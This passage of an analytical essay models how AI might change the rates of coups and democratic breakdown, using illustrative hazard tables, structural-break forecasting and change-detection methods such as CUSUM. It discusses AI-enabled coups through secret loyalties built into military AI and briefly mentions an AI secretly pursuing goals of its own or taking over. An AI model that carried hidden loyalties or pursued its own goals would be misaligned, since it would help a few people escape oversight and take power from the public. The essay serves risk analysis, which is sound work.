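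Uhlig and colleagues also found that the stable areas of the map changed over time. Between 1900 and 1930, colonies and monarchies in the middle of the map were among the most stable. That area was no longer stable by mid-century, and a new stable area appeared at the autocratic extreme between 1960 and 1990. Only the democratic area was stable throughout. A model with a fixed transition matrix could not represent these changes.

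The apparent weakening of both extremes since 1990 is less convincing, because the analysis excludes any country that had not moved by the end of the data. This removes the longest waits before a move, most often in recent decades.

### Three hazard states for the AI transition

An AI version of the model needs at least three hazard states. The first is the ordinary risk of recent decades. The second is a dangerous transition in which AI can replace soldiers and officials but safeguards against its misuse are still weak. The third is a settled state in which political regimes rarely change. The numbers in this table are invented, and the rates for ordinary risk are the same as in an earlier example.

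| Hazard state | Democracies becoming autocracies, per year | Autocracies becoming democracies, per year | Moving to the next hazard state, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous transition | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Settled | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

The settled state includes both democracies that are safe because their safeguards work and autocracies that are locked in because their rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. Both have the same hazard state, so the model has to track the political regime separately.

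Let *h* be the rate at which democracies become autocracies during the transition, *r* the rate at which autocracies become democracies, and *e* the rate at which the transition ends. A country that enters the transition as a democracy will be an autocracy at the end of it with probability

*h* / (*h* + *r* + *e*) = 0.03 / 0.15 = 20 per cent.

A country that enters the transition as an autocracy has an 87 per cent chance of being one at the end, even if it democratised in between. The outcome depends on the length of the transition as well as the hazard. An average length of 20 years instead of 10 raises the 20 per cent to 30 per cent, and an average of five years lowers it to 12 per cent.

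Over the 50 years after that, a settled democracy has about a 5 per cent chance of breaking down, and a settled autocracy has about the same chance of becoming a democracy. The hazard of democratic breakdown is a tenth of its ordinary level, whether most countries ended the transition as democracies or as autocracies. An analyst looking only at that hazard could mistake a world of lasting dictatorships for an unusually safe one. Analysts could misread low coup counts in the same way, since a ruler with obedient automated forces has little to fear from generals. A forecast therefore needs to include the share of countries, or of people, under autocracy.

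A long period without change does not prove that an autocracy is permanent. Albania's dictatorship barely moved on Uhlig and colleagues' map between 1960 and 1990, and it collapsed soon afterwards. The table gives settled autocracies a small chance of ending because no finite record could show that the chance is zero.

If the dangerous transition has not yet begun, historical data are enough to estimate only two of the nine numbers in the table, namely the rates of regime change under ordinary risk. The decades without a transition are weak evidence even about the chance of entering one, because for most of that time no AI system could have started one.

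Bayesian methods do not solve this problem. Klimm's model assigns a small probability even to transitions that have never happened. A move that never occurred in 500 country-years would get a probability of about 1 in 10,500, but that number depends on the prior, as it did for the democracy with no breakdown in 80 years. Klimm at least has historical examples of both the state a country leaves and the state it enters. For a hazard state that no country has been in, there are no observed transitions to add to the prior, so the estimate remains whatever the analyst assumed (discussed in the next section).

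The value assumed for *h* during the transition can determine the forecast. A democracy has an 8 per cent chance of coming out of the transition as an autocracy if *h* is 0.01 and a 71 per cent chance if *h* is 0.30, yet both values fit the historical record equally well.

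## Forecasting across a break that has not yet been observed

A forecast that allows for a future break needs today's hazard, a date for the break, and a hazard to apply afterwards. Past data may give a good estimate of the first, but they don't determine the other two. Change-point methods can't estimate them either, because they compare events before and after a date, and there are no data yet from after the break. The forecaster has to get both from other sources. Combining the three inputs takes only simple probability, and the calculation shows which ones matter most.

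### The event probability when the break date is unknown

Suppose the annual hazard is *a* for the first *s* years of a *T*-year period and *b* after the break. If *s* is known, the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−*as* − *b*(*T* − *s*)). With invented values of *a* = 0.5 per cent, *b* = 5 per cent and *T* = 10, that probability is 39 per cent if the break happens immediately, 24 per cent if it happens after five years, 9 per cent if it happens after nine years and 4.9 per cent if it never happens.

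With an unknown date, the forecaster averages over all the possible ones. The simplest assumption is that the break arrives at a constant rate *d*. A country can then get through *T* years without an event in two ways. There may be neither a break nor an event, which has a probability of exp(−(*a* + *d*)*T*). Or a break may come after *s* years, with no event before or after it. The probability density of that path is

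*d* exp(−*ds*) × exp(−*as*) × exp(−*b*(*T* − *s*)).

Adding up this second path over every *s* from 0 to *T*, and subtracting both ways of surviving from 1, gives

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−(a+d)T</sup> − *d* × (e<sup>−bT</sup> − e<sup>−(a+d)T</sup>) / (*a* + *d* − *b*).

(If *b* happens to equal *a* + *d*, the last term becomes *dT*e<sup>−bT</sup>.)

If *d* is 10 per cent a year, also an invented figure, a break within the decade is 63 per cent likely. The chance of neither a break nor an event is 35.0 per cent, and the chance of a break but no event is 46.7 per cent. That leaves an 18.4 per cent chance of at least one event, almost four times the 4.9 per cent from stable extrapolation. If the break instead lowers the hazard to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one event is 3.5 per cent. A forecaster who thinks the break is equally likely to raise the hazard to 5 per cent or leave it unchanged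 would get 11.6 per cent.

The next table starts from the 18.4 per cent forecast and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value, per year | Forecast if halved | Forecast if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard before the break, *a* | 0.5% | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| Arrival rate of the break, *d* | 10% | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Hazard after the break, *b* | 5% | 11.4% | 29.1% |

The forecast depends most on the hazard after the break, which no one has observed, and least on the historical hazard, which researchers have spent decades estimating. The gap between forecasts with and without a break widens with the horizon. Over 30 years, extrapolating a stable hazard gives a cumulative risk of 14 per cent, while a break to a 5 per cent hazard gives 63 per cent.

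A break can raise the ten-year probability more than it can lower it. Even if the break removed all danger, the probability would fall only to 3.1 per cent, because the country would still be at risk in the years before it. A sufficiently dangerous break could raise the probability to as much as 65 per cent. A forecaster who has no idea which way the hazard will move should therefore usually give a forecast above the historical rate.

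Forecasters considering several values of *b* should calculate the probability for each value and average those probabilities, rather than average the hazards first. For hazards of 0.5 and 5 per cent, averaging the probabilities gives 11.6 per cent over ten years and 38 per cent over 30 years. Putting the average hazard of 2.75 per cent into the formula gives 12.2 per cent and 45 per cent.

### How economists forecast through breaks

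Interest rates have had enough structural breaks for economists to treat the breaks as a sample. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) studied the monthly rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997 in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, which the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2006. They found six breaks, which divide the record into seven periods, each with its own typical level, persistence and volatility. They assumed that the seven sets of parameters came from one common distribution, which they also estimated.

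The forecast is an average over many simulated futures. A new break can occur in any month, and when one does, the simulation draws new parameters from the common distribution. The forecast for next month depends almost entirely on the most recent period, but the common distribution has more influence on the forecast for five years ahead, because a break has had more time to occur.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the 60 months after 1997. Its typical error was 1.36 percentage points, against 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that ignored future breaks. Interest rates fell steeply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was an extreme outlier about two-thirds of the time under a forecast that assumed no new break, but never under the forecast that allowed for breaks. This is encouraging, but all 60 forecasts were for one series and started from the same month, so they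 amount to roughly one successful test. Pesaran and colleagues also expect a forecast that assumes no new break to do well when there is plenty of data since the last break and another is unlikely soon.

The next period will probably resemble earlier ones if their parameters were similar, but it could be almost anything if those parameters were far apart. Maheu and Gordon take a different approach and describe the period after a break with a subjective prior. Anyone forecasting the effect of AI on coups has to choose between extrapolating from past periods and using a subjective prior, or combine the two.

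*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that a forecaster may do best to keep some observations from before a break, accepting some bias in exchange for less random error. Suppose the yearly hazard of democratic breakdown rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent across 115 democracies. Two years later, an estimate from the new data alone would have a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. Adding the ten years before the break would cut that to 0.5. But if the hazard had tripled to 3 per cent, adding the old data would raise the typical error from 1.1 points to 1.7. The right choice therefore depends on the size of the break, which the forecaster is still trying to estimate.

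### Whether past political breaks are a fair sample

A researcher applying the Treasury-bill method to political hazards would have few breaks to learn from, and all of them are disputed. Coup attempts per country-year were about 2.3 times as frequent up to 2010 as they have been since. Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939. The risk of democratic breakdown was perhaps two or three times as high between the world wars as in recent decades.

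If these three cases are typical, a break multiplies or divides a hazard by about 2.4. Suppose the logarithm of that factor is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of log 2.4. A tenfold rise, such as from 0.5 to 5 per cent, then has a probability of about 1 in 230. But three cases are too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably, and allowing for that uncertainty with Student's *t* distribution raises the probability to about 1 in 25. The calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that a forecaster who learns from past breaks will consider a tenfold rise unlikely and will mostly be guessing how unlikely it is.

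Whether the sample is fair depends on what caused the earlier breaks. The Cold War ended, Western donors began to demand elections, and the great powers stopped fighting one another. Those events changed what plotters and rulers stood to gain or lose, but both still needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders. Forethought expects AI to change that need. If it does, the AI break belongs to a different population, and the three earlier breaks are weak evidence of its size.

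However, nearly every new technology looks unlike its predecessors to the people living through it, and the political record contains no confirmed case of a tenfold jump. A longer record might contain one, but it would not necessarily be reassuring. Davidson argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that democracy has been the exception over most of history. Counting the spread of democracy as a break gives a much wider distribution to draw from, and adds an example of a political order that has lasted only a small fraction of recorded history. The choice of which breaks to include therefore affects *b* in the same way that the choice of reference class affected the historical hazard.

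### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for a risk that affects a forecast even though it never appears in the sample. Mexico fixed the peso's exchange rate against the dollar in 1954 and kept it there until it devalued in 1976. In the years between, investors went on demanding higher interest rates in Mexico than in the United States because they were allowing for a devaluation, which was always possible. Anyone who studied only those years might have concluded that the investors were making the same mistake over and over.

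*Understanding Asset Values* (2000), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a peso problem as a condition in which prices reflect a possible outcome so different from the present that markets look flawed when they are not. Evans's *Peso Problems* defines it as the potential for discrete shifts in the distribution of future shocks, which is closer to the idea of a structural break. The possibility of such a shift is enough to affect what a rational person expects.

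An uneventful record is only weak evidence against such a shift, as with the democracy that had no breakdown in 80 years. In *Non-falsified Expectations and General Equilibrium Asset Pricing*, Danthine and Donaldson (1999) modelled an economy with a very small probability of a depression that never occurs in the sample but is "not rationally excludable". They used the model to study how much that possibility alone can change people's behaviour and asset prices.

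The concept justifies including an unobserved break in a forecast, but doesn't help estimate its probability. There are many events that a forecaster cannot rationally rule out, and most of them will never happen. Economists can sometimes improve their estimates by using data from other countries. In *Peso Problem Explanations for Term Structure Anomalies*, Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall suspected that periods of high interest rates had been rarer in the American data than investors had good reason to expect. They estimated a regime-switching model with data from seven countries, so that other countries' experience could supplement the American data.

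Political scientists could use the same approach if one country automated its army well before the others. Until then there is no foreign experience to draw on, and there would never be any for the first country to automate. The peso case had another advantage because interest rates reflected investors' fears. For democratic breakdown, the closest equivalent is a survey of forecasters.

### What forecasters expect after a break

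The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are authoritarian now, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. The institute also asked about a rapid-progress scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian, and a 5 per cent chance that a third would too.

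The experts' answers are close to what would follow if each of the eight democracies independently had a 12 per cent chance of turning authoritarian by 2040. The chance of losing at least two would then be 25 per cent, and the chance of losing at least three would be 6 per cent. Over 14 years, a 12 per cent chance implies a hazard of about 0.9 per cent a year. If the extra risk begins only in 2030, the hazard after that date is about 1.1 to 1.3 per cent a year, depending on the risk assumed for the years before.

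If *b* is 1.2 per cent, and *a* and *d* are as in the first example, the ten-year probability is 7.3 per cent. This is well above the stable extrapolation and well below the 18.4 per cent given by a *b* of 5 per cent. However, a *b* of 1.2 per cent would be more than 20 times the estimated hazard of 0.05 per cent for democracies at least 50 years old.

The estimate assumes that the eight countries' fates are independent, which they would not be if the same technology reached all of them at once. The more their risks move together, the harder it is to infer any one country's risk from the chance of losing two. The survey also used the Economist Intelligence Unit's classification of countries, which may not match the definitions of breakdown behind the historical rates, and the experts had no data from after the break. Their median is a reasonable starting value for *b*, with a wide range around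 it.

Part of that range reflects choices that governments and companies have yet to make. Forethought argues that countermeasures could reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups to very low levels if work on them starts early enough. If so, *b* depends partly on policy, and a forecast could turn out wrong because it prompted governments to act.

### AI timelines as a prior on the break date

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are the obvious source for *d*, but in late 2026 they are far apart. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published forecasts for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all expect that, in 2027, there will be AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no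 large, deliberate slowdown in development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

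Expressed as a constant arrival rate, *d* is about 0.4 to 0.9 a year under the November forecast and about 0.02 under the panel's. The milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of twentyfold or more.

Recent experience favours the shorter timelines, so it would be a mistake to give the two sets of dates equal weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

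The shorter forecasts have also been unstable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August. By November, a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research had moved the whole group's expectations to 2027. Even their most aggressive model had given that speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. A coup forecast that takes *d* from these sources would have changed substantially during 2026 without any political event.

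These forecasts all concern capabilities, but singular and secret loyalty also depend on deployment. Automating white-collar work would also not be enough to give a leader a loyal army, because that takes machines that can do what soldiers do. In AXRP, Davidson says he expects drones and robots to be run by hundreds of specialised systems that control different equipment and interact in complicated ways, rather than by a single general model. Making all of them answer to one small group might be very hard.

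The simplest way to represent this is with a lag between the capability's arrival and the change in the hazard. The table uses the same *a* of 0.5 per cent and *b* of 5 per cent as before, over ten years.

| Source of the arrival rate | *d*, per year | Hazard changes at once | Hazard changes five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 0.02 | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Invented example | 0.10 | 18.4% | 9.1% |
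| Lifland and colleagues, lower end | 0.4 | 31.9% | 16.0% |
| Lifland and colleagues, upper end | 0.9 | 36.2% | 20.1% |

A lag of five years roughly halves the two highest forecasts. With a lag of ten years or more, every row returns to 4.9 per cent, however soon the capability arrives. Someone who accepts the November timelines and also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions adopt technology over decades could therefore keep the historical rate for the next ten years.

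That position is weaker for exclusive access, since a few people inside a company could use a model the company has not released. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence would exclude such a model because it covers only commercially available systems. A careful forecast would give each route its own lag, short for exclusive access and longer for loyal armies.

### Davidson's 10 per cent

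In an AXRP interview, Davidson puts the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, about the same as his probability of AI itself taking over, but he calls the figure "very made up".

When asked to explain, he starts with developments he considers fairly likely. A very small number of companies build superintelligent AI, and either the government takes control of how they use it or power stays with chief executives who face few effective checks. Those executives want somewhat more power than they have. He cites Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok's instructions as an early example.

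Two further steps seem less likely to Davidson. An executive would have to do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, before the world had put safeguards in place. The plan would then have to work, which means spreading the loyalty through military systems and being confident that the AI was not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Davidson suggests 40 per cent for each of two such steps, which multiply to 16 per cent, so his 10 per cent estimate implies that the likely developments have a joint probability of about 63 per cent. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the two less likely steps. With the 63 per cent held fixed, it falls to 6 per cent if each step is given 30 per cent and rises to 16 per cent if each is given 50.

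The reasoning also leaves out much of the danger, because both of the doubtful steps describe a coup by a company. Davidson thinks a head of state would face fewer technical obstacles, since a president can openly demand loyal systems. He notices the omission while answering and wonders whether he should add the two routes together. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent.

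Davidson's estimate cannot be converted into a hazard without a time horizon, which the exchange does not give. If *a* is the 0.05 per cent rate for older democracies and *d* stays at 10 per cent, his estimate implies a *b* of about 2.9 per cent over the next ten years or about 0.5 per cent over the next 30. The ten-year reading would be much more alarming than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers, and the 30-year reading would be milder. His estimate is useful mainly for its list of steps, because a critic can dispute each one separately.

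### Whether the model only restates a prior

A sceptic could fairly say that this kind of model returns whatever its author put in. Until there are data from after the break, Bayes' rule leaves the prior on *b* unchanged. With *d* fixed at 10 per cent, an author can obtain any ten-year probability between 3.1 and 65 per cent by choosing *b*, and all of them would be consistent with the historical record. Reporting the result to one decimal place can make the author's opinion about *b* look like a measurement.

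The usual reply is that stable extrapolation also depends on a prior. It uses the same formula with *d* set to zero or *b* set equal to *a*, which assigns a probability of 100 per cent to no change in the hazard. Someone who accepts that a break could happen can still arrive at 4.9 per cent, but only if the possible increases and decreases in the hazard offset each other. In the first example, with *b* at either 5 or 0.1 per cent, this requires the lower value to be between nine and ten times as likely as the higher one. Few people who extrapolate the historical rate have argued for those odds.

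The reply is correct, but it does not make the two approaches equally arbitrary. Treisman's forecasts from the 1999 data show that assuming no change has worked reasonably well before, and that assumption cannot be adjusted to reach a preferred answer, as freely chosen values of *b* and *d* can. But Treisman's test covers two decades in which nobody could replace an army with machines, so it is only weak evidence about a period in which someone might.

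Forecasters can use the formula to check whether their beliefs are consistent. Someone who accepts an arrival rate of 0.4 a year, a five-year lag and a rise in the hazard to 5 per cent must forecast 16 per cent, and has to give up one of those beliefs to return to 4.9 per cent. Two people who disagree about the forecast can also use it to find out whether they disagree about the date, the lag or the hazard afterwards.

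Forecasters can settle some of those disagreements sooner than others. By January 2028 it will be clear whether Lifland and colleagues were right about 2027, and procurement records may show how fast armies are automating. Nobody can check an estimate of *b* until the break has happened and enough country-years have accumulated to count the coups and democratic breakdowns that followed.

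## How long event counts take to reveal a break

Once coups or breakdowns begin to occur at a new rate, researchers can start to estimate the hazard after the break from data, but the first few events provide little information about it. A researcher who updates the count every year wants to detect the change early without mistaking every bad year for a break. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. It differs from searching for breaks in a finished series, which is least reliable for the most recent years.

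### Page's running total

Factory inspectors in the 1920s and 1930s raised an alarm if the latest measurement fell outside fixed limits. That rule ignores earlier measurements, so a small change can go unnoticed for a long time (Halme and Koivunen 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule that adds up evidence from successive measurements, now known as CUSUM (cumulative sum).

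For event counts, the researcher chooses a rate *a* before the break and a rate *b* after it. A year with *y* events gets a score equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

score = *y* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*).

The researcher adds the score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and signals a break when the total reaches a threshold. Without the reset, decades at the old rate would build up a large negative total, and a new wave of coups would have to offset it before the total could reach the threshold.

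Suppose the worldwide rate of coup attempts might double from 5 a year, which is close to the average since 2010, to 10. The score for a year with *y* attempts is then 0.693*y* − 5, so eight or more attempts raise the total and seven or fewer lower it. The score averages −1.5 a year at the old rate and +1.9 at the new rate.

A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ years between false alarms. For one false alarm a century, the threshold is ln 100, or 4.6. The table applies the rule to the second half of the invented ten-year series from the section on change-points, in which the rate doubled after year 5. (The last column belongs to a Bayesian method described below.)

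| Year | Events | Score | Running total | Probability that the rate has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −2.2 | 0 | 8% |
| 6 | 9 | +1.2 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 7 | 11 | +2.6 | 3.9 | 32% |
| 8 | 8 | +0.5 | 4.4 | 33% |
| 9 | 10 | +1.9 | 6.3 | 46% |
| 10 | 12 | +3.3 | 9.7 | 70% |

The total passes 4.6 in year 9, the fourth year at the new rate. This threshold usually makes false alarms rarer than the researcher asked for, and Halme and Koivunen note that analysts normally find a more exact one by simulation. For this example, a simple version of the rule subtracts seven from each year's count, keeps the running total from falling below zero, and signals when it reaches five. This version gives a false alarm about once every 95 years, takes 2.3 years on average to detect a doubling, and would have signalled in year 7. If the nine coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 are treated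 as a single year's count, they would have added only two to the total.

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay, the time between a break and the rule's signal, but produces more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with an artificial series whose average rises slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM signals the change 60 observations late. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112. With annual coup counts, a delay of 60 observations would be 60 years.

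### Tracking the time since the last change

CUSUM needs a value for the new rate, which nobody knows in the case of AI. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by keeping a probability for every possible run length, meaning the time since the rate last changed. Each year the method takes three steps:

1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new count is, given only the counts since that run began.
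2. It allows for a set chance, say 5 per cent, that a new run has just started, with a rate drawn from the prior. Otherwise the old run becomes a year longer.
3. It rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

To forecast the next count, the analyst averages over all possible run lengths. The forecast becomes less certain soon after a change because the current run contains little data. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on British coal-mine explosions that killed at least ten people between 1851 and 1962. Like coups, these explosions are infrequent, can be dated, and have no natural upper limit on their number.

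The last column of the table shows the Bayesian result for the invented series, assuming a 5 per cent chance of a change each year and the same prior on the rates as before (exponential, with a mean of 8 events). By year 9, when even the cautious version of CUSUM has signalled a change, the Bayesian probability of a change is still below one half. The comparison favours CUSUM, which started with almost exactly the right rates. A researcher monitoring the effect of AI would not know the rates so accurately in advance, and would have to wait longer, as with the Bayesian method.

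The method also treats the rates before and after a change as independent. That suits someone who thinks advanced AI would make the historical hazard irrelevant, but it means the estimate of the new rate depends heavily on the prior until several events have occurred.

### The delay formula

After a break, CUSUM's total has to climb from around zero to ln γ, and it rises each year by an average of

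*I* = *b* ln(*b*/*a*) − *b* + *a*.

This is the information gained per year. Dividing the height of the climb by its average speed gives the approximate delay, ln γ / *I*. Gary Lorden worked out the underlying theory in 1971 and, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, was the first to look for the rule with the smallest worst-case delay among all rules with the same average time between false alarms. Later results show that when that average time is very long, no rule can do appreciably better than ln γ / *I*.

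The next table allows one false alarm a century. The rate of democratic breakdown comes from Brownlee and Miao's count of 28 breakdowns in 20 years, and all the increases are hypothetical.

| What the researcher counts | Rate before, per year | Rate after, per year | Information per year | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts worldwide, doubling | 5 | 10 | 1.93 | 2.4 years |
| Coup attempts worldwide, up by a fifth | 5 | 6 | 0.09 | 49 years |
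| Democratic breakdowns worldwide, doubling | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.54 | 8.5 years |
| Coups in three leading AI states, up tenfold | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 22 years |
| Coups in three leading AI states, up threefold | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 240 years |

Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay only somewhat, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. Allowing one false alarm a decade instead of one a century would halve every figure in the last column, and allowing only one a millennium would increase each figure by half. The size of the break affects the delay much more. Clauset's estimate that the long peace would need 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant reflects the same difficulty of detecting a moderate change in how often a rare event occurs.

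These figures are rough, because the formula becomes accurate only as the time between false alarms grows very long. The formula counts γ in observations, and the table assumes one observation a year. With monthly counts, a century contains 1,200 observations, and the estimate for a doubling of world coups rises from 2.4 years to 3.7. More frequent data cannot make a well-designed rule slower, so the difference shows how imprecise the formula is. The yearly figure for world coups happens to be close to the simple rule's 2.3 years, but the formula does less well for the leading AI states.

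### One coup, or one quiet year

Suppose that three states lead in AI and that a break raises each one's yearly hazard of a coup from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Their combined hazard rises from 1.5 to 15 per cent. At those rates, the total number of coups stays at zero for decades and then jumps, instead of climbing smoothly.

The size of the jump follows from a version of CUSUM for events in continuous time, which *Fast Change Detection on Proportional Two-Population Hazard Rates* (El Karoui, Loisel and colleagues, 2013) developed to help insurers notice changes in death rates. Each coup multiplies the odds of a break by *b*/*a*, here 10, and each year without one multiplies them by exp(−(*b* − *a*)), here 0.87. If the probability that the break has already happened is 10 per cent, one coup raises it to about 53 per cent, while a year without one lowers it only to 8.8 per cent. It takes 17 years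 without a coup to cancel the effect of one.

This leaves only two sensible rules for the three states. With any threshold up to ln 10, CUSUM signals at the first coup, which comes on average about 7 years after the break. Without a break, it gives a false alarm about every 67 years. With a slightly higher threshold, it signals only when a second coup follows within 17 years of the first. The average delay is then about 14 years, with a false alarm about every 360 years.

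Both delays are shorter than the formula's 22 years, so the formula overestimates them. No threshold gives exactly one false alarm a century, because the interval between false alarms jumps from 67 years to 360. El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017) proved in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time* that CUSUM is optimal for such event processes. Other researchers had assumed this was already settled, but the proof for rising rates was missing because similar jumps make CUSUM's performance discontinuous when the rate goes up.

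Their proof measures delay by the number of events before the alarm, not by elapsed time. The 2013 paper explains that insurers care about how many excess deaths occur before the alarm, and a government has the same reason to count coups. By that measure, the quicker rule has a delay of one coup and the more reliable rule about two. The first clear signal from the event count may therefore be the event that monitoring was meant to prevent. If a ruler with obedient automated forces could make the first seizure of power permanent, that country might never have a second one to confirm the signal.

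Years without a coup in the three leading states are therefore weak evidence that the risk has not risen. Even after a tenfold rise in risk, the three states would have a 47 per cent chance of getting through five years without a coup and a 22 per cent chance of getting through ten. Ten years without a coup would lower the probability of a tenfold break from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but would lower the probability of a threefold break only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

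Those calculations consider only a break that had already happened when the quiet years began. But a break could happen in any year, so a Bayesian monitor adds the chance of a new one each year before updating on that year's events. If that chance is 10 per cent a year, an initial 10 per cent probability that a break has happened rises to 17 per cent after one year without a coup, and keeps rising towards 77 per cent if the quiet continues. If the chance is 2 per cent a year, close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied for artificial general intelligence, the probability rises only to 10.5 per cent after the first quiet year and levels off at about 14 per cent. For anyone who expects powerful AI soon, the absence of coups so far does little to offset the growing chance that the hazard has changed.

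### Pooling countries

Adding more countries would provide more events, but the world has fewer than 200 countries. Hospitals use a similar approach to detect a rise in rare birth defects, and a health service can monitor a very large number of births. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommends a form of CUSUM for that purpose that treats each birth as a separate trial.

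Pooling data across countries shortens the detection delay if the break affects all of them. Suppose 27 other countries have the same 0.5 per cent hazard as the three leading AI states, and that all 30 hazards rise tenfold at once. The pooled data then provide ten times as much information per year, so the delay falls from about 22 years to about 2.2.

If only the three leading states change, the pooled rate rises from 0.15 to 0.285 coups a year, and even a rule designed to detect exactly that increase would take about 96 years to do so. The other 27 countries add only random variation. In the worldwide count, the same change would be an increase from 5 to 5.135 coups a year, which would take some 2,500 years to detect.

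One compromise is to keep a separate CUSUM total for each country and signal when their sum passes a threshold. Halme and Koivunen report that this works well even if the change reaches countries at different times, as AI adoption probably would. Another is to assume that each country has a certain chance of being affected. In their simulations with 100 data streams, methods built for changes in a few streams were the quickest when only one stream changed, but they lost that advantage as more streams changed, while a method suited to widespread change improved. So the researcher still needs some idea of how many countries AI will affect.

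Detection also takes longer when the size of each country's change in hazard is unknown. For *K* streams with unknown changes, a theoretical lower bound on the worst-case delay replaces ln γ with roughly ln γ + (*K*/2) ln ln γ. With 30 countries and a γ of 100, the second term is about 23, five times the first. The bound is only asymptotic, but it suggests that a search allowing a different change in each of many countries could lose much of the speed gained by pooling.

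A researcher can reduce this drawback by choosing the countries in advance, for example those that have automated the largest share of their armed forces. Choosing them after seeing where coups have happened would bring back the problem with the African cluster. Pooling also assumes that coups in different countries have no common cause. A recession that set off several coups at once would look like a lasting break, so the false-alarm rate would be higher than calculated.

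### Failed attempts and plots

Failed coup attempts and conspiracies together outnumber successful coups, so counting them too could speed up detection. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Counting all three gives about two and a half times as many events as counting successes alone. If a break raised all three rates by the same factor, the delay in detecting it would fall by about 60 per cent.

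A conspiracy enters the data only if somebody uncovers or alleges it, so AI could change the number of recorded conspiracies without changing how many there are. Conspiracies make up 24 per cent of the Cline Center's events. If better surveillance tripled the number that governments discovered, the total number of recorded events would rise by 48 per cent with no change in the underlying hazard, and CUSUM would eventually signal a break.

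The bias could also run the other way. If AI lets a smaller group seize power, fewer people know about the plan and could leak it, so recorded plots might decline while the danger grew. Nobody appears to have measured the size of either effect. Failed attempts are more reliable than recorded plots because they happen in the open, but they can also mislead. If AI mainly made attempts more likely to succeed, failures would become rarer as successful coups became more common, and a combined count could stay level. Counting attempts and successes separately would avoid that problem, but each count would include fewer events.

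## Other evidence that a break has begun, and whether AI caused it

Coups and democratic breakdowns are too rare to reveal a break quickly, but AI would have to change other things before it changed how often they happen. On Forethought's account, AI first becomes able to do the work of soldiers and officials. Governments or companies then use it for that work, so a seizure of power needs fewer willing people. Researchers could look for a break at any of these stages.

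| Stage | Possible measure | How often it is available |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Benchmark scores | With most major model releases |
| Deployment in armed forces, police and administration | Share of the work that AI does | No regular public series appears to exist |
| Cooperation needed | Number of people who have to take part in a seizure of power | Only after an attempt, if investigators reconstruct it |
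| Access to the strongest models | Lag between the strongest models and openly available ones | With each release, but not for models kept secret |
| Level of democracy | Expert-coded indices such as V-Dem's | Yearly |

### Change-points in AI capability

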